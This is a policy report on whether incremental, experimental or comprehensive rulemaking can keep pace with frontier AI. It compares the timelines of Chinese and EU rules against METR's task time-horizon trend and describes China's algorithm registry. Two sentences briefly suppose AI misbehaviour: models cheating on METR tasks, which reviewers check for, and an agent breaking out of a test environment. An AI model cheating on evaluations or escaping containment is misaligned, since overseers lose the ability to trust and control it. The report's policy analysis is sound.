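# Incremental and Experimental Rulemaking for Frontier AI, and Whether It Can Keep Pace

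## What incremental, experimental and comprehensive rulemaking are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them, which are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. A rule that names one year's models can fail to cover the next year's. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, favours tailored rules for frontier systems but concedes that the rules' scope will have to change along with the industry.

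In this report, rulemaking means the making of binding rules by any public body, including legislatures that pass statutes, ministries that issue measures, and agencies that write regulations under powers given by statute. Incremental rulemaking means regulating through a sequence of narrow rules, each covering one technology, use or risk. A comprehensive framework is one law that covers most uses and risks of AI under a common structure. Experimental rulemaking means designing rules to produce evidence and revising them in response to it. Its usual devices are the pilot (a policy tried in selected places or firms before a decision on wider adoption), the regulatory sandbox (a supervised scheme in which selected firms test a product under adapted rules) and the sunset clause (an expiry date written into a rule).

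"Incremental" and "comprehensive" describe how much a rule covers, while "experimental" describes how a rule changes after adoption. Either an incremental or a comprehensive rule can therefore be experimental.

### Scope and revisability

A rule's scope is separate from how easily its content can be changed. Real laws can be narrow or broad, and either kind can be easy or hard to change. Assuming that narrow rules are flexible and broad laws are rigid conflates the two properties. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) also conflates them, though it argues nearly the opposite, that rules written for one technology become brittle while general law adapts.

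| | Content hard to change | Content open to revision |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Delaney Clause on food additives (US, 1958) | Zero-emission vehicle mandate (California, 1990), with a review every two years |
| Broad scope | Ozone provisions of the Clean Air Act Amendments (US, 1990) | AI Act (EU, in force 2024, amended 2026) |

The three American cases come from *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, bans any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Its drafters thought carcinogens were rare, but scientists soon found that perhaps half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most foods held traces of possible carcinogens. Although the rule was very narrow, it stayed wrong for decades. Federal agencies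 tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts repeatedly held that only Congress could change the clause. Congress did not act until 1996, when it exempted only pesticide residues and left the ban on other additives in force.

A single law can contain a fixed part that depends on a part regulators can revise. The 1990 ozone provisions of the Clean Air Act, a very broad statute, failed for this reason. Congress set stricter duties for states the further they exceeded the existing ozone limit of 0.12 parts per million, averaged over one hour. But the Act also required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the limit and the way it was measured, so the scale of duties no longer made sense, and years of litigation followed.

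California's regulators required carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles from model year 1998 and scheduled a review every two years. The reviews led to many delays and changes. Marchant and colleagues identify drawbacks, including uncertainty and strategic behaviour by the parties, but regulators did adjust the programme as expectations about the technology changed.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) records that the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and that a later regulation, 2026/1744, changed the schedule for several of its duties on high-risk systems. This change shows that the Act is revisable, but it doesn't make the Act experimental, since legislators can revise a law for reasons that have little to do with evidence. For example, when the European Commission announced in autumn 2025 that it would reopen the Act, commentators saw the influence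 of the Trump administration, according to Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026).

A third difference between these cases is who has the authority to change the rule. The food regulators knew the Delaney Clause was out of date but had no power to change it. The Californian regulators could revise their mandate because they had written it themselves. When one regime moves faster than another, the reason may be that its rules are narrower, that they are easier to revise, or that the body issuing them has more power, though observers probably credit narrowness too readily.

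### Where the ideas come from

*The Science of "Muddling Through"* (Lindblom, 1959) is the classic defence of making policy in small steps. Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, compared two methods. Under the "root" method, officials settle their values first and then analyse the options for achieving them. Under the "branch" method, which he thought wiser, they choose aims and means together by comparing a limited set of options. Officials using this method expect to revisit their choices because policy, he wrote, "is made and re-made endlessly".

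He gave four reasons why this avoids serious, lasting mistakes. Officials learn from past steps what further, similar steps will probably do. No single step has to reach the final goal, so they don't have to make predictions beyond anyone's knowledge. They can use each new step to test the predictions behind the previous one. And they can often fix an error sooner than if they took bigger steps, further apart.

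Lindblom's argument assumes that the consequences of one step will show before the next is due. That seems a fair assumption for a rule on labelling AI-generated images, but it is a poor one for a very large harm that happens only once, because there is no smaller, earlier error to learn from. The argument is therefore strongest for frequent and visible harms, and some of the risks people associate with frontier AI are neither frequent nor visible.

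In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge (1980) described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still change it easily but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later, the harms are plain, but the technology has become part of the economy and control is "costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the early ignorance to the technology itself, which is still changing and whose effects appear only once people deploy it at scale.

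Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that writers cite the dilemma far more often than Collingridge's way out of it. Drawing on Lindblom, Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices that are easy to correct, where mistakes show quickly, remedies cost little and other options stay open. He warned against technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Frontier AI, which depends on very large data centres, has several of these features. Collingridge was mostly writing about choosing technologies, so applying his advice to choosing rules is an extension, though a natural one. Rules can also be very hard to correct, as the Delaney Clause shows.

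The third source is what Marchant and colleagues call the pacing problem, the gap between fast technology and slow law. Many laws are written as if the world will not change, as the ozone provisions were, and the institutions that could update them are slowing down. A legislature tends to act when a crisis creates an opportunity, and may then not return to the subject for years or decades. American agencies have to produce more and more analysis for a rule to survive in court, so they write fewer new rules and leave old ones unchanged, which administrative lawyers call ossification.

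Laws that assume conditions won't change and agencies that are slow to write rules need different remedies. A review clause addresses the first problem but does much less about the second, because an agency that needs five years to write a rule may need nearly as long to revise it.

Much of the evidence for the pacing problem comes from examples and from experts who say the law has fallen behind their own field. Marchant, whose chapter sets out the problem, acknowledges that scholars dispute the extent and causes of ossification. He also accepts that delay is sometimes right, because rules that come too early can lock in inferior technology. In 2011, he thought it was too early to regulate nanotechnology. Trigger-based regulation turns this caution into policy. A government lets a technology develop and intervenes once a concrete risk appears.

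### Vertical and horizontal rules

Most comparisons of China and the EU use the terms "horizontal" and "vertical." O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023) set them out in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. In a horizontal approach, regulators write one comprehensive regulation for the many effects AI can have. In a vertical approach, they write different regulations for different applications or types of AI. The EU leans toward the horizontal approach and China toward the vertical one. China's first two vertical regulations covered recommendation algorithms and synthetic media such as deepfakes.

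Neither the EU's approach nor China's is purely horizontal or vertical. The AI Act sorts uses of AI into risk categories but leaves most of the precise requirements to standards bodies, national regulators and courts, which work case by case. China's separate rules share an algorithm registry, a filing system in which developers report how they train and use certain algorithms. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan conclude that neither a horizontal nor a vertical approach is enough on its own. A purely horizontal law can't give specific instructions for every application, and unconnected vertical rules complicate compliance for both regulators and companies. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) reaches a similar view, forecasting that effective regulation will depend less on one exhaustive statute than on instruments that work together, such as evaluation standards, reporting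 duties and reviews linked to capability thresholds. The forecast draws on emerging practice, and nobody has yet tested it against outcomes.

Rules aimed at a specific technology can be expected to fall behind as the technology changes. In the Carnegie essay, the two analysts argue that some Chinese requirements avoid this because their wording is so vague that regulators can use them to force almost any change on a company. If so, part of China's ability to respond quickly comes from the discretion of bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator, and a government whose regulators have less discretion could copy the narrow rules without getting the same results.

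### The best case for each approach

A government that regulates incrementally can act on a specific harm without first agreeing on what to do about AI in general. It can also fit the remedy to the harm. For example, a duty to get consent before altering someone's face or voice makes sense for deepfakes but is irrelevant to an algorithm that dispatches delivery drivers. When regulators write the next rule, they reuse the tools that worked. If the piecemeal method proves insufficient, they can use what they learned to write a broader law. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan note that Chinese internet regulation developed this way before the country's Cybersecurity Law.

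The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses lists problems with rules made for one technology, in a chapter that Askland summarises in the introduction to the Marchant volume. Such rules may leave gaps, and running several regimes side by side costs money. The rules also tend to assume technological conditions that soon change, and narrow drafting can favour narrow groups. Gaps look like the most serious problem for frontier AI, because one general-purpose model can serve so many uses that no list of them will be complete.

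The best argument for experimental rulemaking is that it eases the Collingridge dilemma, because officials who can easily correct a rule can act early, even with poor information. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reject the choice between regulating badly now and waiting for clarity, because it assumes that governments get only one chance to regulate. They argue that waiting is also a decision, much like letting pollution continue before starting to clean it up. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), which examines regulatory learning under the AI Act, goes further and argues that some legal uncertainty is necessary, because regulators and firms learn by working out together what an abstract requirement means in practice.

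Firms that have to invest under such rules may find the uncertainty less appealing. Revision can also fail in other ways. Askland notes that legislatures often renew laws with sunset clauses without looking hard at how they performed. Rules can also change with the government of the day, as when American requirements to explain algorithmic credit decisions were reversed between the Trump and Biden administrations. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser concede that agreement on rules is hard to reach and that institutions prefer stability once they have it.

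A comprehensive framework is in principle the fastest of the three approaches, an advantage its critics tend to underrate. When a new use of AI appears, regulators can place it in an existing category and act under powers they already hold, without waiting for a new statute. The risks of different applications also raise recurring questions of transparency, robustness and accountability, so a government can concentrate its few experts on those. Developers know in advance which tools the regulator has. A single law can also cover areas where an overstretched sectoral regulator would never have addressed AI.

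O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan attach two conditions to this. The legislature must be able to amend the law, because a static horizontal regulation is unlikely to hold up, and the bodies that fill in the details must be able to resist capture by industry. Dickinson offers a deeper argument for generality, that fraud remains fraud whatever tool the fraudster uses. But he is defending tort, contract and criminal law, which judges develop case by case, against any new AI statute. His objections, that legislators can't gather the knowledge they need and that large incumbents shape the rules, apply to a comprehensive AI law at least as strongly as to a narrow one. His alternative can be slow too. In the 2001 Microsoft antitrust case, the appeals court remarked that it was judging conduct six years old, which it called an eternity in the computer industry.

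### Two tests

The comparison between these approaches rests on how quickly they respond to new risks and how much expertise they leave with the regulator.

The measure of response is regulatory lag, the time from the appearance of a capability or risk to the enforcement of a rule that addresses it. Good evidence gives dates for the risk's first appearance, the rule's proposal and adoption, the day its duties apply and the first enforcement action. Adoption dates alone are misleading because duties can apply later. The AI Act's bans on certain practices applied only from February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force, and other duties came later still. Where an older law already covers the new risk, the lag should be counted as ending when a regulator enforces that law, even if nobody wrote a new rule. A quick rule should get no credit if it addresses the wrong danger. Mayer-Schönberger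 and Gasser recall that the authorities in the early days of steam trains worried about passengers suffocating at speed and neglected the boilers, which exploded. The most informative cases are ones where two regimes faced the same risk at about the same time, but even then one has to ask whether the faster regime was faster because its rules were narrow, because they were easy to revise or because its regulator needed nobody's permission.

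Expertise is part of regulatory capacity, which is the staff, technical knowledge, access to information and legal powers a regulator can use. The best evidence that a regulator has gained expertise would be a later rule or enforcement decision that was different because of something it learned from an earlier one. Counts of registry filings, sandbox participants or new hires are weaker evidence, since a regulator can collect thousands of filings that nobody with the right training reads.

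A country can also have plenty of expertise that its regulator lacks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that Britain might keep its AI Security Institute, which houses government expertise on advanced AI, separate from an independent regulator of frontier companies, with the institute informing the regulator. The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies in which industry has historically led. This test therefore depends on how much of the available knowledge the regulator can obtain, understand and use against a company that disagrees.

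## How long rules take, and how far AI moves meanwhile

Regulatory lag is the time it takes officials to notice a new risk, draft a rule, consult on the draft, adopt a final text, put it into effect and bring a first case. Public records cover the middle stages best. Governments date their drafts and final texts, but they don't record when an official first became worried about a risk such as deepfakes, and a first case can end in a private warning.

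### Dates for six rules

The making of China's rule on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see next in news, video and shopping apps, is unusually well documented. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces official concern to 2017, when the Communist Party turned on the technology company ByteDance because algorithms were setting its readers' news feeds. A party document of December 2020 called for measures. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September (translated in Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2021, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Opinion-seeking Draft)*). The preamble to the final text, *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services* (CAC, 2021), records that the CAC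 approved the rule at an internal meeting on 16 November, three other ministries agreed to it, and the heads of all four bodies issued it on 31 December, to take effect on 1 March 2022.

Consultation took 30 days, the CAC's revisions 51, the remaining steps to signature 45, and the wait for the rule to take effect 60, for a total of six months. Counted from 2017, the lag is more than four years, and officials spent most of that time noticing the problem and working out what to do.

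The rule on AI companions, chatbots built for a lasting emotional relationship with the user, followed a similar timetable. The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice on the draft companion measures (2025) is dated 27 December 2025 and invited comments until 25 January. Five agencies issued the final text on 10 April 2026, and it came into force on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, reports that after the consultation the agencies narrowed the rule's scope and dropped a duty that companies would have struggled to meet at scale.

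Regulators largely choose how long to wait before a rule takes effect. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Regulatory Thread and Compliance Boundaries of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction* that ten Chinese departments issued measures on ethics review of AI research on 2 April 2026 and put them into effect the same day. Companies offering AI companions, by contrast, had three months to prepare.

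| Rule | Draft or proposal | Final text | In effect | Draft to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms (China) | 27 Aug 2021 | 31 Dec 2021 | 1 Mar 2022 | 6 months |
| Deep synthesis, or AI-generated media (China) | 28 Jan 2022 | 25 Nov 2022 | 10 Jan 2023 | 11 months |
| Generative AI (China) | 11 Apr 2023 | 10 Jul 2023 | 15 Aug 2023 | 4 months |
| Labelling of AI-generated content (China) | 14 Sep 2024 | 7 Mar 2025 | 1 Sep 2025 | 12 months |
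| AI companions (China) | 27 Dec 2025 | 10 Apr 2026 | 15 Jul 2026 | 7 months |
| AI Act, rules on general-purpose models (EU) | 21 Apr 2021 | 13 Jun 2024 | Duties 2 Aug 2025; enforcement powers 2 Aug 2026 | 51 months; 63 months |

The Chinese rules were much quicker, but the last column exaggerates the difference. The CAC publishes a draft when much of its internal work is done, whereas a European Commission proposal starts the negotiations between the European Parliament and the member states. The AI Act also covers far more than any of the Chinese rules. Its 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators added one during the negotiations.

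A fairer comparison measures both times from the same event, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. China's rule on generative AI took effect eight and a half months later. The AI Act's duties for makers of such models applied after 32 months, and the Commission could enforce them after 44.

Older laws complicate even this comparison. China's deep synthesis rule technically covered most generative AI, and it took effect six weeks after ChatGPT came out. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023 under the EU's general data protection law, months before China finalized its new rule. Enforcing an older law also ends the lag, so Europe's lag was four months for at least the privacy risks of chatbots.

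### Who may issue the rule

China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022) classes the recommendation algorithm rule as a "departmental rule", which ministries and agencies issue without a vote in the legislature. The CAC does need other ministries to sign when a rule touches their work, but bringing them into this one took weeks rather than years. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Translation*, record that the draft put the CAC alone in charge and that the final text added other authorities.

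The CAC's power to issue narrow rules depends on broad statutes that China's national legislature had already passed. The companion rule cites the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as its basis, according to the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa's translation of the *Interim Measures* (2026). A government without such statutes would have to pass one before its agency could move at the CAC's pace.

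The Chinese cases alone can't show whether the speed comes from this power or from the narrowness of the rules, because every CAC rule in the table is also narrow. Other cases separate the two explanations.

| Rulemaker | Who else has a say | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Ministries that co-sign | AI companion rule (narrow) | 7 months, draft to effect |
| China's national legislature | Communist Party leadership | Personal Information Protection Law (broad) | 12 months, draft to effect |
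| California's legislature | The governor | Senate Bill 243 on companion chatbots (narrow) | 11 months, bill to effect |
| US federal agencies | White House reviewers and courts | 16 rules from several agencies (mostly narrow) | About 4 years, start of work to final text |
| EU legislature | Parliament and member states must both agree | AI Act (broad) | 39 months, proposal to entry into force |

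Broad scope did little to slow China's Personal Information Protection Law once a draft was public. The draft was published in October 2020 and the law took effect in November 2021, which is about as long as the narrow rules on deep synthesis and labelling took. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, on the same subject, took more than six years from proposal to application.

American agencies can also issue narrow rules under existing statutes, but they are slow. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, answers the important ones, publishes a final rule with its reasons and then waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The White House reviews the most significant rules before publication, and a court can strike a rule down if the agency ignored a serious objection. The Government Accountability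 Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, followed 16 rules in a 2009 study and found that they took about four years on average from the start of work to publication, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. These figures start from an earlier point in the process than those in the table of dates, so the gap with China is somewhat smaller than it looks.

Congress has exempted export controls from most of these procedures, so the government can issue them very quickly. The Commerce Department issued its controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022 without first publishing a draft for comment, and all of them were in force two weeks later.

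So China's speed seems to come more from how few bodies can delay or block a rule than from the rules' narrow scope. Narrow scope still helps, probably most where many people have to agree. California's legislature passed a law on companion chatbots in under a year, and the law took effect in January 2026, six months before the Chinese rule on the same products. The same legislature seems unlikely to pass a general AI law that quickly.

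Breadth may also slow China down before any draft appears, and a count that starts with a published draft leaves out that delay. In 2023 Sheehan expected a comprehensive AI law in the years ahead. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that by April 2026 three groups of Chinese scholars had proposed versions of one, while two articles in state media had argued that it was too early for one.

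### What a time horizon measures

A lag in rulemaking matters more the further AI advances during it. The most widely used measure of that progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. A model then attempts each task six times, with software that lets it use tools, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. In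 its simplest form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures difficulty. It is not the time a model can work unattended, and models usually finish a task several times faster than the people did.

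By mid-2026 the tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore added harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

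The growth rate is more reliable than any single model's estimated horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty (METR, January 2026). In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

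Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore raised difficulty much less than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The usual assumption holds up fairly well outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, which is somewhat reassuring because the best models are now far beyond that range.

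Whether progress on these tasks carries over to other work is much less clear. Most are self-contained software tasks whose answers a program can check. When models operated a computer by looking at the screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software, according to METR's January post. The November tests also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of that gap must come from comparing different kinds of tasks, but Naam also finds that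 OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. For messy work, the 3.6-month doubling is therefore more plausibly an upper estimate of the pace of progress than a central one.

### Growth during a lag

If horizons double every 3.6 months, a lag of L months contains L/3.6 doublings, and the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/3.6).

| Lag | A rule that took about this long | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
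|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | AI companions (draft to effect) | 3.8 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | Labelling (draft to effect) | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 36 months | AI Act (proposal to final text, roughly) | 1,000 times | 35 times |

A horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 104 hours, or two and a half working weeks, during a seven-month lag. It would reach about 270 hours after 12 months and about 27,600 hours, or nearly fourteen years of full-time work, after 36 months.

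That last number is not a forecast. In its January post, METR calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", because all of its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. Small errors in the doubling time also compound over long periods. If the true doubling time is within 10% of 3.6 months, horizons could grow by anywhere from about 550 to 2,200 times over 36 months. Over seven months, the range is only 3.4 to 4.5 times. The calculation is useful for comparing lags of up to a year or so. Beyond that, it mainly shows that a regulator can't know how capable AI will be when its rule takes effect.

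The current rate also can't be applied to earlier years, because growth was slower then. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Applying the current rate to the 39 months between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force would suggest that horizons grew more than 1,800-fold. The seven-month rate gives growth of just under fifty-fold.

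By the same formula, a regulator that wants a rule in effect before horizons grow by a factor of k has 3.6 × log₂(k) months from the day work starts. For a factor of four, that is 7.2 months. Three of the five Chinese rules would meet that deadline if the time were counted from the published draft, but the recommendation algorithm rule would miss it by years if counting began at the first official concern.

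Task length does not measure danger, however. Anyone can make a convincing deepfake with a model that has a very short horizon. The harm a companion chatbot does to teenagers depends on how many of them use it and how attached they become, and a model that can write software for a week without help isn't obviously worse in that respect. Longer horizons matter more for attacks on computer networks, which take many dependent steps, but the danger there also depends on who has access to the model and how good the defences are. A tenfold increase in horizon during a year's lag could greatly increase one risk and leave another unchanged.

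### Why some rules age faster

Some rules are out of date by the time they take effect, while others last for decades. The difference depends largely on whether the fact a rule is based on is likely to change.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. This threshold is easy to check and gives companies a clear line, but it is a proxy for the model's capability, and the relation between computing and capability keeps shifting. Suppose better training methods halve the computing needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a developer could match the models that legislators had in mind with an eighth of the threshold amount, and the presumption would not apply. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, unremarkable models will cross the threshold. The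 Commission can adjust the threshold because it can come to miss some capable models while also covering unremarkable ones.

A duty to report serious incidents becomes outdated more slowly. A death or a failed hospital system is serious whichever model caused it and however the developer trained it, so nobody has to rewrite the duty when a new kind of model appears. But the duty produces information only after something has gone wrong, and its definition of an incident can also become outdated. For example, an AI agent that breaks out of a test environment and harms no one may fall outside a definition written with injuries in mind.

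Rules that name a type of product lie in between. The CAC finalised its deep synthesis rule five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rule's definition was broad enough to include most generative AI, but the agency had written it mainly with faked images and video in mind. Within five months it published a draft on generative AI that, in Sheehan's account, covered almost the same ground with more attention to text and training data.

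Delay harms some of these rules more than others. If an incident-reporting duty takes effect a year late, the regulator loses a year of reports, but the duty still makes sense. A compute threshold that takes effect a year late may by then be set at the wrong level. Legislators who expect a long negotiation would do better to write the reporting duty into the statute and leave the threshold to a body that can change it quickly.

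## How each Chinese AI rule builds on the one before

When a Chinese AI rule falls behind the technology, the government usually leaves it in force and issues another that reuses tools from earlier rules and adds duties to address new concerns. It regulated online content this way before it regulated AI. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Zhang counts more than 30 regulations of online content and finds that the CAC began adding security assessments to several of them in 2017. In 2018 it required assessments of services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity", which roughly means that they can sway many people's views or move them to act together. Providers still have to report an algorithm to the state if they meet much the same test.

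### Five rules and what prompted them

| Rule | Main concern | Tools reused | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms (2021) | News feeds outside party control | Content controls, security assessment | Algorithm registry, users' right to switch recommendations off |
| Deep synthesis (2022) | Deepfakes | Registry, security assessment | Labels and watermarks, filing by technology suppliers |
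| Generative AI (2023) | Chatbots after ChatGPT | Registry, security assessment, labels | Duties on training data |
| Labelling (2025) | AI content that people can't recognise | Labels, registry | Hidden labels in file data, checks by platforms |
| AI companions (2026) | Emotional dependence, especially among minors | Registry, security assessment | Modes for different ages, ban on virtual partners for minors |

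The quarrel with ByteDance that led to the recommendation algorithm rule centred on its news app, Toutiao. Zhang recounts that in April 2018 app stores temporarily removed Toutiao for circulating inappropriate content, and the authorities made ByteDance combine its algorithm with human review. Officials then added other concerns to the draft. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes a 2020 magazine article about how delivery apps' algorithms exploited and endangered food delivery workers. The article caused a public outcry, and within a year officials had written protections for these workers into the rule. Provisions against unfair pricing came out of the government's 2021 campaign against large technology companies.

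This "narrow" rule covers a good deal, though the term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in its text. Platforms must manually adjust their lists of trending topics to match official priorities. Users can delete the tags that an app uses to profile them and demand an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests. Companies that schedule workers by algorithm must respect those workers' rights to fair pay and rest.

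Deepfakes alarmed officials in the same years, after face-swap videos caught the public's attention. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, promoted "deep synthesis" as a blander name for the technology, and the CAC adopted it. Under the deep synthesis rule, providers must put a digital watermark in everything their systems generate and a conspicuous label on anything that might mislead the public. They must register users under their real names and remind anyone who edits a person's face or voice to get that person's consent. The rule also extended the registry's filing requirement to firms that supply the underlying technology to other companies' apps.

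The labelling rule expanded the deep synthesis rule's short provisions on labels into a system. Providers add visible labels to what people see and hear, and hidden labels to the file's metadata. Platforms then check uploaded files for the hidden labels and warn viewers. Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, lists the labelling rule among those that refer back to the filing duty of 2021. The companion rule also uses that duty. SESEC, a European standards project in China, found that the draft companion rule largely built on the existing framework. China Daily reports that the final rule combines algorithm filing and security assessment with a new sandbox platform for AI safety.

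### How the algorithm registry works

*What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes the registry as one of the earliest experiments in building tools to govern algorithms.

1. A company works out whether its algorithm can influence public opinion or mobilise people. If it can, the company has to file.
2. The company writes an "algorithm security self-assessment report". The Chinese word for "security" also means "safety", so the report can cover both.
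3. Within ten working days of launching the service, the company enters its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and the self-assessment into an online system. It also reports how it trained the algorithm and on which datasets.
4. If the filing is complete, the CAC has 30 working days to register it and issue a number.
5. The CAC publishes a limited version of the filing, and the company displays the number in its app or on its website. The self-assessment stays with the government.

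Companies file algorithms rather than products, and Sheehan found that some had made more than five filings for a single app. Filing by algorithm suits a shopping app, in which one algorithm ranks the goods and another filters the reviews. It works less well for a general-purpose model, which may both write code and comfort a lonely teenager.

Filing became much more demanding for chatbots. Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, a digest of a WIRED article, explains that developers must show how their products avoid 31 categories of risk, including gender discrimination, psychological harm and violations of "core socialist values". A company submits its filing to the local office of the CAC, which forwards it to the central office for final approval. The product appears in the public registry only after that approval.

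A Chinese technical standard of February 2024 sets out the tests used for these filings. The developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank that covers the 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. On separate sets of questions, the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. Without the 5% limit, a model that refused everything would pass.

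Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two views. Zhang cites lawyers who have observed that many firms now only register their assessments with local offices, while Sheehan thinks regulators came to treat registration more like licensing. Both can be right, because the CAC runs two tracks. A company that offers its own model to the public goes through the full process, while a company whose app only calls a model the CAC has already accepted can register locally.

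The 2021 procedure lets companies file after launch, and the final generative AI rule refers to that procedure. Government approval before launch therefore seems to have developed mostly through practice. The CAC gained a much stronger power from the existing filing procedure without having to write that power into the new rule. This would be harder for an agency whose decisions companies could easily challenge in court.

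The registry also still selects models by their political influence. A developer doesn't have to file a model it uses only inside its own laboratories, however good the model is at breaking into computer networks, because such a model doesn't sway public opinion. This is a serious gap for frontier AI, and regulators have left it open every time they reused the registry.

### From "true and accurate" to reasonable effort

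The deep synthesis rule, finished five days before ChatGPT appeared, soon looked inadequate for chatbots, because a label that warns viewers about a fake face does little about invented facts in an essay. Sheehan adds that the rule applied only to internet services, so it did not cover software that runs offline.

The authorities acted before issuing a new rule. By February 2023, Zhang notes, they had told Tencent and Ant Group, a financial technology company, not to offer ChatGPT through their platforms. The CAC released its draft rule on generative AI in April, and the final version in July was considerably milder.

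| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Illegal output | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | No deadline |
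| Misuse by users | Providers must suspend or end service, even for breaches of social or commercial ethics | Providers may start with a warning or restrictions, and only illegal conduct counts |
| Services not open to the public | No clear exemption | Exempt |

Under the draft, a single false answer could have put a provider in breach. No developer could have met that standard, because companies train language models on text from millions of websites, much of it false or one-sided, and the models sometimes generate false statements. Under the final text, Zhang explains, liability is closer to negligence, so a company that takes reasonable care can comply even if its chatbot makes mistakes.

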